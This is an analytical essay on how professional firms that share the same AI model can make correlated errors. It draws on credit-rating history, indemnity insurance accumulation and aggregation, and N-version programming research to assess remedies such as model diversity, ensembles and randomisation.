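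Investors therefore paid for a second opinion that gave them little protection. The agencies used similar methods but still disagreed, and investors could have learned from the disagreement if the published ratings had reflected it. Professional advice could lose its independence in the same way. If a company tells two accountancy firms that it will hire whichever one approves its tax scheme, both may approve it, even if they use different AI models and one model's output advised against it.

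### Whether competition improved ratings

Before the crisis, many American politicians and regulators thought more competition would improve ratings. Fitch's growth offered a way to test this because it was much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that S&P's and Moody's ratings became worse where Fitch gained market share. The two agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one test, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

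Becker and Milbourn checked whether default was harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew, and found that company accounts predicted it no less well there. Fitch also had not grown faster where borrowing or profits were rising. One explanation they offer is that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits. A strong rival reduces those profits, which weakens the agency's reason to refuse a customer who wants a higher rating.

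Competition also gave borrowers a new way to reach investment grade. Until July 2005, a widely used Lehman Brothers bond index classified bonds by the lower of their S&P and Moody's ratings, so a bond that either agency rated as junk counted as junk. The index then switched to the middle of the S&P, Moody's and Fitch ratings. If S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, a Fitch rating could now settle it, so the borrower had a reason to pay for one.

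Later studies differ on how general the effect is. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined Fitch's growth in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after controlling more closely for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. It also found that stricter regulation weakened any tendency of agencies to win business with generous ratings.

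The evidence therefore undermines the assumption that adding suppliers will reliably improve ratings, though it doesn't establish that competition usually makes them worse. A new supplier contributes an independent judgment only if it examines the evidence for itself and doesn't lose customers by giving an unwelcome answer.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Small investors were in much the same position as small professional firms are now. A local pension fund couldn't analyse thousands of mortgages, just as a sole practitioner can't test an AI model on thousands of legal questions. Both pay, directly or indirectly, for someone else to do the checking, and both can reasonably assume that larger users would have noticed a serious fault.

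Feedback is also slow in both cases. Defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client dies. Internal review doesn't always catch mistakes in the meantime. The SEC found that one medium-sized agency had failed to apply all the required methods to a borrower for about five years, although several of its committees had assessed the rating in that time.

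AI models are harder to inspect than the rating tools were. Fitch published a description of its CDO model, with a spreadsheet version that anyone could download, so a sceptical investor could find the assumed correlation and try a different one. A lawyer can't open a foundation model and find the assumption behind its reading of a statute. But the openness of the rating tools also let banks design securities that only just met the standard for AAA.

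The largest difference is that financial rules required many investors to use the approved agencies' ratings, while no comparable rule requires solicitors or accountants to use a particular AI model. Negligence law gives them only an indirect reason to use one. But the three agencies persisted after 2010, which suggests that private requirements could still have a similar effect. If professional insurers or large corporate clients accepted only two or three AI products, small firms would have little choice but to use them, even if no law required it.

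The firm that uses an AI product also usually pays for it, whereas bond issuers paid for their own ratings. The AI developer therefore has no issuer paying it in the hope of a favourable answer. It may still gain from answers that please users, but a lawyer who loses a case because of a flattering answer has a reason to change products. Investors who received inflated ratings could not take their business elsewhere in the same way, because they were not the agency's customers.

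Losses from bad credit ratings also spread differently from losses from bad tax advice. Many banks had bought AAA securities with borrowed money, so a modest fall in value could wipe out their own capital, and their forced sales pushed prices down for everyone else. By contrast, if an accountant gives one client the wrong advice about a tax relief, other clients' tax returns are unaffected unless their accountants made the same mistake.

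Professionals are responsible for the work they sign, whereas investors could largely treat a rating as the finished judgment. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, professionals who each caught half of a shared model's mistakes halved the number of firms that gave wrong advice. But human changes do not always help. Griffin and Tang found that the agency's staff had the final say over its model and that their changes made the ratings less accurate. A solicitor whose client wants to hear that a deal is lawful may face similar pressure to overrule a model's correct answer that it is unlawful.

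Finally, the mortgage ratings all depended on American house prices, so one fall in prices tested nearly all of them at once. Professional advice covers thousands of unrelated questions, so no single event would expose all of a foundation model's mistakes. A court ruling on one common clause might reveal the same error in hundreds of firms' contracts, but it would not show whether their advice on tax, employment or divorce was wrong.

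## Who pays when many firms make the same mistake

Professional indemnity insurance, which American insurers call errors and omissions cover, pays clients who lose money through a professional's negligence. A sole practitioner could rarely pay a £100,000 claim, but an insurer that covers 1,000 firms can pay a few such claims out of everyone's premiums. This works because claims against separate firms have mostly had separate causes, which may no longer be true if the firms use the same AI model.

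### From the client to the compensation fund

The client bears the loss first, and continues to bear it if nobody notices the mistake. A client who notices has to prove negligence, which could be harder if a court accepts that careful professionals ordinarily relied on the same tool. If the claim succeeds, the firm pays an agreed first part of the compensation, called the excess, and its insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. The insurer may recover some of its payment from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

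Other solicitors can have to pay too. In England and Wales they finance a compensation fund, which mainly helps clients whose solicitor stole their money or had no insurance. The fund doesn't normally cover honest mistakes by insured firms, and thefts alone can cost it a lot. The Law Gazette reported that £60 million of client money went missing at Axiom Ince, a law firm that collapsed in 2023, and £40 million at PM Law more recently.

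### Why insurers need claims to be independent

Accumulation is an insurer's exposure to many claims from one cause. A flood insurer limits it by covering only some of the houses beside the same river.

Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 firms in the earlier example, and every client who receives wrong advice claims £100,000. Firms are wrong 2% of the time with or without a shared model, so each question costs the insurer £2 million on average. If the firms' errors are independent, the insurer nearly always pays between £1 million and £3 million. If the firms share a model, the insurer has a 96% chance of paying nothing and a 4% chance of paying about £50 million.

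Insurers in Britain and the EU must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table assumes that one such question comes up each year, that the insurer has no other business or running costs, and that its investors want a 10% annual return on the extra capital.

| | Independent errors | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims | £2 million | £2 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | £3.2 million | £52 million |
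| Capital needed beyond average claims | £1.2 million | £50 million |
| Premium per firm | £2,100 | £7,000 |

Each firm pays a premium more than three times as high with the shared model. The difference is smaller in practice because real insurers cover many risks. With ten unrelated questions a year, the shared model would raise the premium by only about 60%, because it would rarely get more than two or three wrong.

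An insurer could also set the price too low. If one question comes up each year, there is about a two-thirds chance that the shared model causes no claims in ten years. An insurer that looked only at those ten years might think the risk had disappeared. Insurers could also charge too much. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned that insurers unable to test AI models independently might raise prices to allow for the uncertainty, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

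The timing of claims can make accumulation worse. English solicitors' policies generally cover claims that clients first make during the policy year, even if the advice is older. If firms give the same wrong advice for five years before a court ruling exposes it, most of the claims could arrive in one year.

Dividing the firms among ten insurers doesn't remove the problem, because each would have a 4% chance of a £5 million loss, and all ten losses would happen at the same time. A reinsurer that covered all ten would face the combined £50 million loss, but it also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unrelated to a misread statute, and a major hurricane costs far more. If all 8,928 regulated law firms in England and Wales used the model and advised on the question, the loss would be about £450 million. That would be serious for solicitors' insurers but manageable for the world's reinsurers.

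Claims against professionals can accumulate without AI. *Insurance Trends Report 2026* (2026), by Beale & Co, a law firm that works for insurers, says claims over bad advice on research and development tax relief "are not abating". Many advisers can misunderstand the same relief, though perhaps in different ways.

### Excesses and policy limits

An insurer can reduce its share of the £50 million by raising the excess. With an excess of £10,000 per claim, the firms would pay £5 million and the insurer £45 million. At £50,000, each side would pay £25 million. But a firm with a turnover of £400,000 may not have £50,000 to spare. If a firm in England and Wales fails to pay its excess within 30 days, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms for solicitors' insurance allow the client to require the insurer to pay it instead.

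Policy limits help the insurer even less. The minimum terms require cover of at least £3 million per claim for most incorporated firms and £2 million for others, far above the £100,000 in the example. They also forbid a cap on the policy's total payments. Many American policies have a yearly cap, which protects the insurer against repeated mistakes by one firm. But each firm has its own cap, so the insurer has little protection if 500 firms make one mistake each.

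The insurer could instead avoid covering too many firms that use the same model, but it would need to know which model each firm uses. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to insurers at Lloyd's of London, Hopkins (2026) suggested seven questions for firms applying for cover. They included who would check the AI's output and what training staff would receive, but not which foundation model a product used.

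### One claim or many

Insurers often treat related claims as one, a practice called aggregation. The SRA terms allow this for claims arising from "similar acts or omissions, in a series of related matters or transactions". But aggregation applies within one firm's policy, so claims against 500 separately insured firms don't become one claim with one limit.

Aggregation matters more when one firm repeats a model's mistake. Suppose a firm gives 40 clients the same wrong advice, and its policy has a £2 million limit and a £10,000 excess. The result depends on the size of the claims:

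| Each client's loss | How the policy treats the claims | Firm pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | As 40 claims | £400,000 | £3.6 million |
| £100,000 | As one claim | £2 million | £2 million |
| £9,000 | As 40 claims | £360,000 | Nothing |
| £9,000 | As one claim | £10,000 | £350,000 |

Aggregation therefore protects the insurer when losses are large and the firm when they are small. In the second row, a small firm would probably go bankrupt and leave its clients with only part of their money.

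English law would probably treat such claims as separate if the clients had nothing else in common. In the UK Supreme Court case *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), investors in two failed holiday resorts, one in Turkey and one in Morocco, claimed more than £10 million from the developers' solicitors, alleging that the solicitors had released their money without adequate security. The insurer wanted to treat all the claims as one, with a £3 million limit.

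The court accepted that the alleged errors were similar, but held that the transactions also had to be connected in some way. On the facts then before it, the court was willing to combine the claims of investors in the same resort, who shared a trust and a project, but not claims about different resorts. Forty clients linked only by their solicitor's software have even less in common than the two groups of investors, who dealt with the same developer.

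An insurer could still argue that all 40 claims arose from one act, the firm's decision to adopt a faulty tool. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association report, which Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan summarise, predicts difficult disputes over repeated AI errors and predicts that insurers will strengthen their aggregation clauses. Solicitors' insurers can do so only to a limited extent because the minimum terms restrict which claims they can combine.

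Insurers can have a similar dispute with their reinsurers. Suppose one of the ten insurers above has a contract that pays for losses over £1 million from any one event. If its 50 claims count as one event, the reinsurer pays £4 million of the £5 million. If they count as 50 events, each is too small and the reinsurer pays nothing. An insurer with plenty of reinsurance could therefore still have no cover for a shared error.

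### Warnings from people with cover to sell

The reinsurance broker Lockton Re argued in a February 2026 report that spreading business across countries and industries gives insurers too little protection if their customers use nearly identical AI systems, according to Si (2026) in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, warned in a March report that a serious flaw in one widely used model could cause claims "across thousands of unrelated policyholders simultaneously", as quoted in The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*.

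Both brokers wrote their reports with companies that sell AI insurance, Armilla and Testudo respectively. The brokers earn money by arranging reinsurance. Their reasoning about accumulation is sound, but it doesn't show how likely a large shared loss is.

Gallagher Re also reported that American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. That figure is weak evidence about lawsuits over professional advice, because most AI litigation has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

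Other insurance specialists are less worried, though they were discussing cyberattacks rather than wrong advice. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that analysts at the broker Guy Carpenter suggested AI alone doesn't create the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers.

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025, and they rated the potential impact of wrong AI advice by professionals as "moderate". At most 19 people answered. Of these, 58% (about 11 people) thought such a loss might reach the full policy limit, and 89% considered firms' precautions adequate. They had little claims data, and the survey compared losses with a single policy's limit, so it didn't measure how much insurers could lose in total if many firms made the same mistake.

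Solicitors' insurers have not raised prices across the market in response. *Solicitors' PII Market Report* (2026), by the broker Howden, says that many firms obtained lower rates at the April 2026 renewal, though insurers still asked about AI. Bristol Law Society's *October 2025 PII renewal trends* (2025) had reported no significant claims involving AI. Insurers may think the risk is small, or competition may be stopping them from charging for it.

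### Whether AI exclusions reach professional advice

Until recently, most liability policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI-related losses that the insurer hadn't priced. In January 2026, the American company Verisk, whose standard wordings many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain one.

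Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers harm such as injuries and damaged property. Claims over bad legal or tax advice normally come under professional indemnity insurance, which these exclusions mostly don't affect.

In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional indemnity (errors and omissions) policies, among others. Hopkins showed the London market an absolute exclusion barring any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI by anyone. An accountant with such a policy could lose cover for a whole report because AI drafted one paragraph. The exclusion also applies to failure to detect someone else's AI-generated content, so even a firm that never used AI could lose cover.

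It isn't clear how many professional firms have accepted such terms. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers might avoid broad exclusions to keep their policies attractive. An exclusion only moves the loss from the insurer to the firm and its clients. If it applied to all 1,000 firms, about 500 would each owe a client £100,000, and clients would bear whatever the firms couldn't pay.

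Solicitors in England and Wales have better protection. The minimum terms for their insurance permit only a fixed list of exclusions, and AI isn't on it. An insurer can't refuse to pay a client even if the solicitor lied about using AI, though it can seek reimbursement from the solicitor. Insurers may exclude some losses from computer failures, but they must still pay clients' claims. If an AI outage makes a solicitor miss a deadline, the policy covers the client's loss but needn't cover the firm's lost income.

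Insurers have tried to narrow this protection before. When the regulator added a clause on cyber losses, some insurers argued for less cover than solicitors already had, according to Legal Futures' *SRA approves cyber-losses clause despite insurer concerns*. The regulator kept the existing protection for clients. The minimum terms don't govern extra cover that firms buy above the compulsory amount, so insurers could exclude AI there. Lockton's *The advantages of solicitors’ minimum terms and conditions* notes that other professions have weaker standard cover, so accountants and other professionals have reason to check their own policies.

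### Recovering money from the vendor

A firm that pays a claim may try to recover the money from the application vendor. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re report by Hill and Pocock, says that vendors often cap their liability and that courts increasingly hold the organisation using the AI responsible for its failures.

Suppose each firm pays £3,000 a year for a product, and the vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fees. The 500 firms that gave wrong advice could recover at most £1.5 million of the £50 million from the vendor. Their insurers could recover no more, because an insurer that sues in a firm's name has only the firm's rights. English courts can strike out unreasonable limits in a supplier's standard terms, but a firm would have to sue to find out whether its limit was unreasonable, and its contract might be governed by foreign law.

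The vendor also has a good defence if the professional should have caught the mistake. In the example, the other 500 firms did catch it. Olivier Roth of the Solicitors Regulation Authority told the Law Gazette that generative AI should be "a tool to support professional judgement, not a replacement for it". A client would also find it hard to sue the developer directly, because English negligence law rarely allows claims for purely financial loss against a company that took on no responsibility to the client.

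Some firms could owe the vendor money if their contracts make them compensate it for claims arising from their use of the product. Small firms that accept the vendor's standard terms may never have noticed such a clause. The SRA terms let a firm's insurer exclude this liability.

There is a reasonable case for making vendors pay more, because a vendor can correct a fault once for everyone, whereas each firm can only check its own work. But removing the cap wouldn't guarantee payment. The vendor in the example earns £3 million a year from these firms, so a £50 million bill would take almost 17 years of that income. Its insurer would face the same accumulation of claims. Firms might also check less carefully if they expected the vendor to pay for their mistakes.

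### Correlated losses and systemic losses

A loss is correlated when one cause affects many firms. It becomes systemic when the damage spreads to others or stops a service that people depend on. If insurers paid all 500 claims and every firm stayed open, the loss would be correlated but not systemic.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, set out how AI could contribute to a financial crisis. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. It lists five sources of systemic risk:

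- **Liquidity mismatch:** banks may have to repay depositors at once but can't quickly sell their loans.
- **Common exposure:** many institutions face the same danger.
- **Interconnectedness:** one institution's losses spread to others through their dealings.
- **Lack of substitutes:** few suppliers can provide an essential service.
- **Leverage:** institutions that have borrowed heavily can be forced to sell, as banks were in the mortgage crisis.

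Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that using similar AI models can worsen four of the five risks. For instance, banks whose models react to bad news in the same way may all sell at once. They reasoned about how such effects could arise but did not measure their strength. They also stress that the risks come from how people deploy AI, not from the technology itself.

Small professional firms have common exposure, but liquidity mismatch and leverage matter much less. Solicitors keep clients' money in separate accounts, and legal advice is not an asset that firms can sell off in a panic. Most small firms also borrow far less than banks do relative to their assets. Losses could still spread through insurance, the courts and audited accounts.

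Losses would most plausibly spread to other solicitors' firms through insurance, because solicitors can't practise without it. If a large shared loss made several insurers leave the market, even firms that had never used the model could struggle to find cover. Any that failed to find it would have to close after a short grace period, and their clients would lose their solicitors because of other firms' mistakes. If an insurer became insolvent, the firms it covered would all have to find new insurance within the same four weeks.

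A £50 million loss probably wouldn't cause this. Spread across every law firm in England and Wales over five years, it would add about £1,100 a year to each firm's premium. Insurers are cutting rates, which suggests that if one insurer left, others would take its business. The regulator could also extend the grace period. Until 2013, firms that couldn't find an insurer could join a pool backed by insurers.

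Courts seem less likely to be overwhelmed. The county courts in England and Wales receive more than a million claims a year, so 500 more would make little difference, and many would settle. One ruling on the shared mistake could also guide the rest. A small specialist tribunal might have more trouble if thousands of people needed to correct the same error in their tax returns or appeal late.

Shared audit errors come closest to the financial danger that Cecchetti and colleagues describe. An auditor's client pays for the audit, but banks and investors also rely on it. If auditors using one model missed the same accounting trick at many companies, banks might lend too much to them. When the trick was discovered, lenders might stop trusting even sound companies' accounts and refuse those companies credit. However, most small companies in Britain don't need an audit, and larger firms audit most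 of the companies whose failure would threaten the wider economy. This risk therefore depends more on large accountancy networks than on small practices.

In medicine, harm from a shared error would spread less through insurance in England, because a state scheme has covered GPs' NHS negligence claims since 2019. A large shared error would cost taxpayers money but wouldn't leave GPs without that cover. The harm could instead spread through waiting lists. If an AI tool missed the same sign of cancer in thousands of scans, hospitals would have to recheck them all, and other patients would wait longer for results.

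## Whether using several models restores independence

Using several models may reduce the mistakes that firms share because they rely on the same model, but how much it helps depends on who uses the models and how. A firm can protect its own clients by checking one model's answer against a second model's. If different firms use different models, one mistake is less likely to reach all of them. If every firm uses the same ensemble, a system that combines the outputs of several models into one answer, this can reduce the average number of errors. Firms can also add randomness to their decisions, which mainly helps people whom every firm would otherwise turn away because they all use the same model.

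In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, the model is wrong on 4% of questions. Suppose several such models are available, the correlation between their errors is 0.40 (the average measured earlier for small open models), and models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer. Two models are then both wrong on 1.7% of questions (0.04² + 0.40 × 0.04 × 0.96), compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent.

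Correlations between pairs don't determine how often three models fail together. The table's figures for three models therefore come from the beta-binomial distribution, a standard formula that lets difficulty vary between questions.

| Arrangement | Wrong firms on average | Questions on which about 500 firms are wrong | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use one model | 20 | 4.0% | 2.0 |
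| A third of firms use each of three models | 20 | 1.0% | 3.4 |
| All firms check the same model against the same second one | 8 | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| All firms use the majority answer of the same three models | 15 | 3.1% | 2.0 |

Spreading firms across three models doesn't help a client who asks only one firm, because the risk of wrong advice is still 2%. It does help an insurer that covers all the firms, since all three models are wrong together on only 1% of questions. But at least one model is wrong on about 8%, so smaller clusters of errors become more common.

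A shared ensemble reduces the average number of wrong firms from 20 to 15, but whenever most of its models are wrong, every firm still receives the same wrong answer. The effective number stays at about 2. If nobody checked the ensemble's answers, all 1,000 firms would be right or wrong together.

The figure for checking assumes that the professional researches every question on which the two models disagree, about 4.6% of the total, and always finds the right answer. The second model helps by identifying those questions. A professional who instead picked one of the two answers at random would gain nothing, because the error rate would return to 4%.

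Each extra supplier adds less independence than the one before. If 1,000 firms divide equally between two suppliers instead of all using one, the standard deviation of the number of firms that get the answer wrong falls from 98 to 82. It falls to 76 with three suppliers, 67 with ten, and 62 if every firm uses a different model. Extra suppliers may do more to limit outages, provided they don't share a host.

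### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tried a similar remedy decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Some safety systems used only two versions and treated disagreement as a warning. The Airbus A310's flap controls disconnected themselves if the two programs' outputs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

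Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

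Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 tests, whereas independent failures would have overlapped on about two.

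About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Experience did little to prevent shared mistakes, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

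Part of the explanation is the one given earlier for AI models, that some inputs are harder than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out this idea, which comes from the researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

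P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing on a random input would be E[θ]², where θ is the chance that a program fails on a given input. The actual chance is E[θ]² plus the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose programs never fail on 99% of inputs and have a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest. A single program then fails on an average of one input in 1,000. Two separately written programs both fail on one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

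Knight and Leveson also suggested that ordinary testing may remove one-off mistakes but leave shared ones, because testers tend to misunderstand the same things as programmers. If that is also true of AI, a developer that tests its models more carefully could improve them but also make their remaining errors more alike.

### Why several versions still helped

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students argued that the experiment's methods were too casual. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Researchers in a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

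Voting still reduced failures in both studies. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, while three programs voting together failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed only about once. In the NASA study, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) concluded that several versions were more reliable than one good one, especially where failure is expensive. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence of some improvement but no agreement about its size.

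In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs had the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

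Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program but less well against a mistake that many programs shared.

In a broader test, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to 12 models, mostly small or older ones (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. That was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for an unconventional solution,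 hardly changed which tests the programs failed.

Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. If the same is true of legal and medical models, a second model will help least with unusual clients and patients, who may need it most.

Votes on professional advice are also harder to count. Each program in the 1986 experiment produced 241 yes-or-no results, which a computer could compare exactly. Two letters of advice can use different words but reach the same conclusion, or look almost identical but differ on the one point that matters. Someone has to judge whether the letters agree, and another AI model used as the judge may miss the same point.

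### Training models to fail differently

Developers might instead train models so that their errors overlap less. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one training dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

Cohen and colleagues consider *k* firms that each make a yes-or-no decision about the same person, where one answer is correct. If each firm's model had learned from separate data and erred on this person with probability *q*, all *k* would be wrong with probability *q*ᵏ. They want a similar result when the models learn from one dataset.

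Whether a second model avoids the first one's mistake depends on what caused it. Training usually involves some random choices. If an unlucky choice caused the mistake, a model retrained on the same data with new random choices may avoid it. If the data were misleading about the person being assessed, the retrained model will probably repeat the mistake.

The main theorem therefore requires a training method whose answers depend little on which sample of data it receives. If the random choices stay the same and the data change, the model's answer about any given person must change with probability at most η. If *q* is also below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √η over the choice of data:

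P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √η)ᵏ

The proof starts with the usual answer for each set of random choices, meaning the answer it produces on most datasets. At most a share 2*q* of the sets have a wrong usual answer, because each such set errs on at least half of the datasets and the average error is *q*. On all but a share √η of datasets, at most a share √η of the sets give an answer other than their usual one. On those datasets, a single training run is therefore wrong with probability at most 2*q* + √η. Since each of the *k* runs makes its own random choices, all *k* are wrong with probability at most (2*q* + √η)^*k*.

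For example, if *q* is 5% and η is 0.0001, the theorem implies that, for at least 99% of datasets, the chance that three models all fail is at most 0.13%. One shared model would fail 5% of the time, and three models with separate data would all fail 0.0125% of the time.

The amount of data such a stable method needs grows roughly with the square of 1/η or faster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would usually do better to collect *k* times as much data and train each model on its own share. The theorem is useful mainly when the developer needs a stable training method for another reason.

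Retraining on the same dataset can't supply information the dataset lacks. If datasets of a given size contain one member of a rare group on average, there is about a 37% chance that a particular dataset contains none, and every model trained on it may then fail that group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, however many models the developer trains.

Vendors usually build legal AI products on the same foundation model. Cohen and colleagues show that this can make joint failure more likely even if each vendor's later training is independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the foundation model has a blind spot about a certain kind of person. If it does, each product errs 41% of the time, and otherwise each errs 1% of the time. The average error rate is 5%, but three products built on the same model all fail together 0.7% of the time. Three products with the same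 average error rate but built on separately trained models would all fail together 0.0125% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues proved these results mathematically but did not test them on language models, and they leave text generation to future work. The results apply to yes-or-no decisions with a fixed correct answer, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a loan. The theorem also assumes that the training method usually gives the right answer about the person concerned, so it does not help with a question that most models get wrong.

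### One ensemble for every firm

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture can perform as well as a set of separate models if its one system is an ensemble of them. The shared system could run each firm's model for that firm, which would produce the same results as separate models. It could also do better by combining information from the models.

In one simulation, firms hired from 1,000 candidates. Each firm's estimate of a candidate's value contained a random error, typically half as large as the differences between candidates. The hires were best when every firm used the average of all the estimates, slightly worse when each firm used its own estimate, and worst when all firms shared a single estimate. Averaging lets each decision use every firm's information instead of only one firm's.

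The simulated errors were independent, so averaging across 25 firms reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.40, averaging would reduce the typical error only to about 0.33, and adding more models could never bring it below about 0.32.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an ensemble is practical in hiring. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's a candidate's social media posts, and gathering both for every candidate could cost more than it is worth. Including human recruiters' judgments would require every recruiter to assess every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

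A firm can easily send one legal question to three foundation models, but the models may all have learned from the same web pages. An ensemble gains more from a source that the other models lack, such as a specialist's notes or a firm's record of which arguments succeeded in court, but these are expensive to collect and often confidential. The argument for ensembles also concerns average quality, so it does not solve the insurer's problem of many claims arriving at once.

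### Choosing at random

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who helped devise the measure of outcome homogenization, prefers randomisation to a market of different but fixed algorithms. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, people whom a shared system excludes everywhere could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Creel, Shomik Jain and Ashia Wilson also argue that organisations should add some randomness when they use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with weaker claims to something should have a smaller chance of getting it, but still some chance.

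Suppose three law firms use the same model to choose no-win, no-fee cases, and it scores a sound claim just below the cut-off. If all three follow the score, the claimant gets no lawyer. If each instead accepts 30% of borderline claims at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one accepts. A hopeless claim with the same score is just as likely to be accepted, so randomisation is useful only where the model's scores don't separate sound claims from hopeless ones.

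Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires a lottery in which the best candidate has the best odds. They think it may be fairer to give that candidate the job. Their objection is weaker in borderline cases, because the difference between two candidates' scores may be no larger than the model's usual error.

A solicitor who had time for only one of two claims that looked equally strong could probably defend choosing between them at random. Random advice is much harder to defend. If an appeal deadline is 21 days, a client gains nothing from a system that occasionally gives it as 28. When two treatments are both reasonable, the patient's values should decide between them. Since the *Montgomery* case in 2015, British doctors have had a duty to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, and a doctor who secretly chose at random would breach it.

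Randomising a firm's working methods is easier to justify than randomising what it tells clients. A firm could choose at random which files a second professional reviews, or a vendor could send each question to one of three models at random. If the three were equally accurate, no client would be worse off on average, and the 1,000 firms would be spread across the models without buying anything new. The vendor could also compare the models' error rates fairly, because each model would have received a random selection of questions. It would need to record which model answered each question so that it could warn the affected firms when it found a fault.

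### What the EU requires of credit ratings

The EU has had a diversity requirement for credit ratings since 2013. Article 8c of its Credit Rating Agencies Regulation requires an issuer that wants a rating for a structured finance instrument, such as a mortgage-backed security, to appoint at least two agencies, which must rate it independently of each other. Article 8d requires any issuer that plans to appoint two or more agencies for the same debt to consider appointing at least one with no more than 10% of the market, if a suitable one is available. If the issuer doesn't appoint one, it must document that.

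The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the agencies, publishes their market shares each year so that issuers can apply the 10% test. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earn roughly nine-tenths of the industry's revenue in the EU. The duty to consider a smaller agency has therefore not ended their dominance, although their share might have been higher without it.

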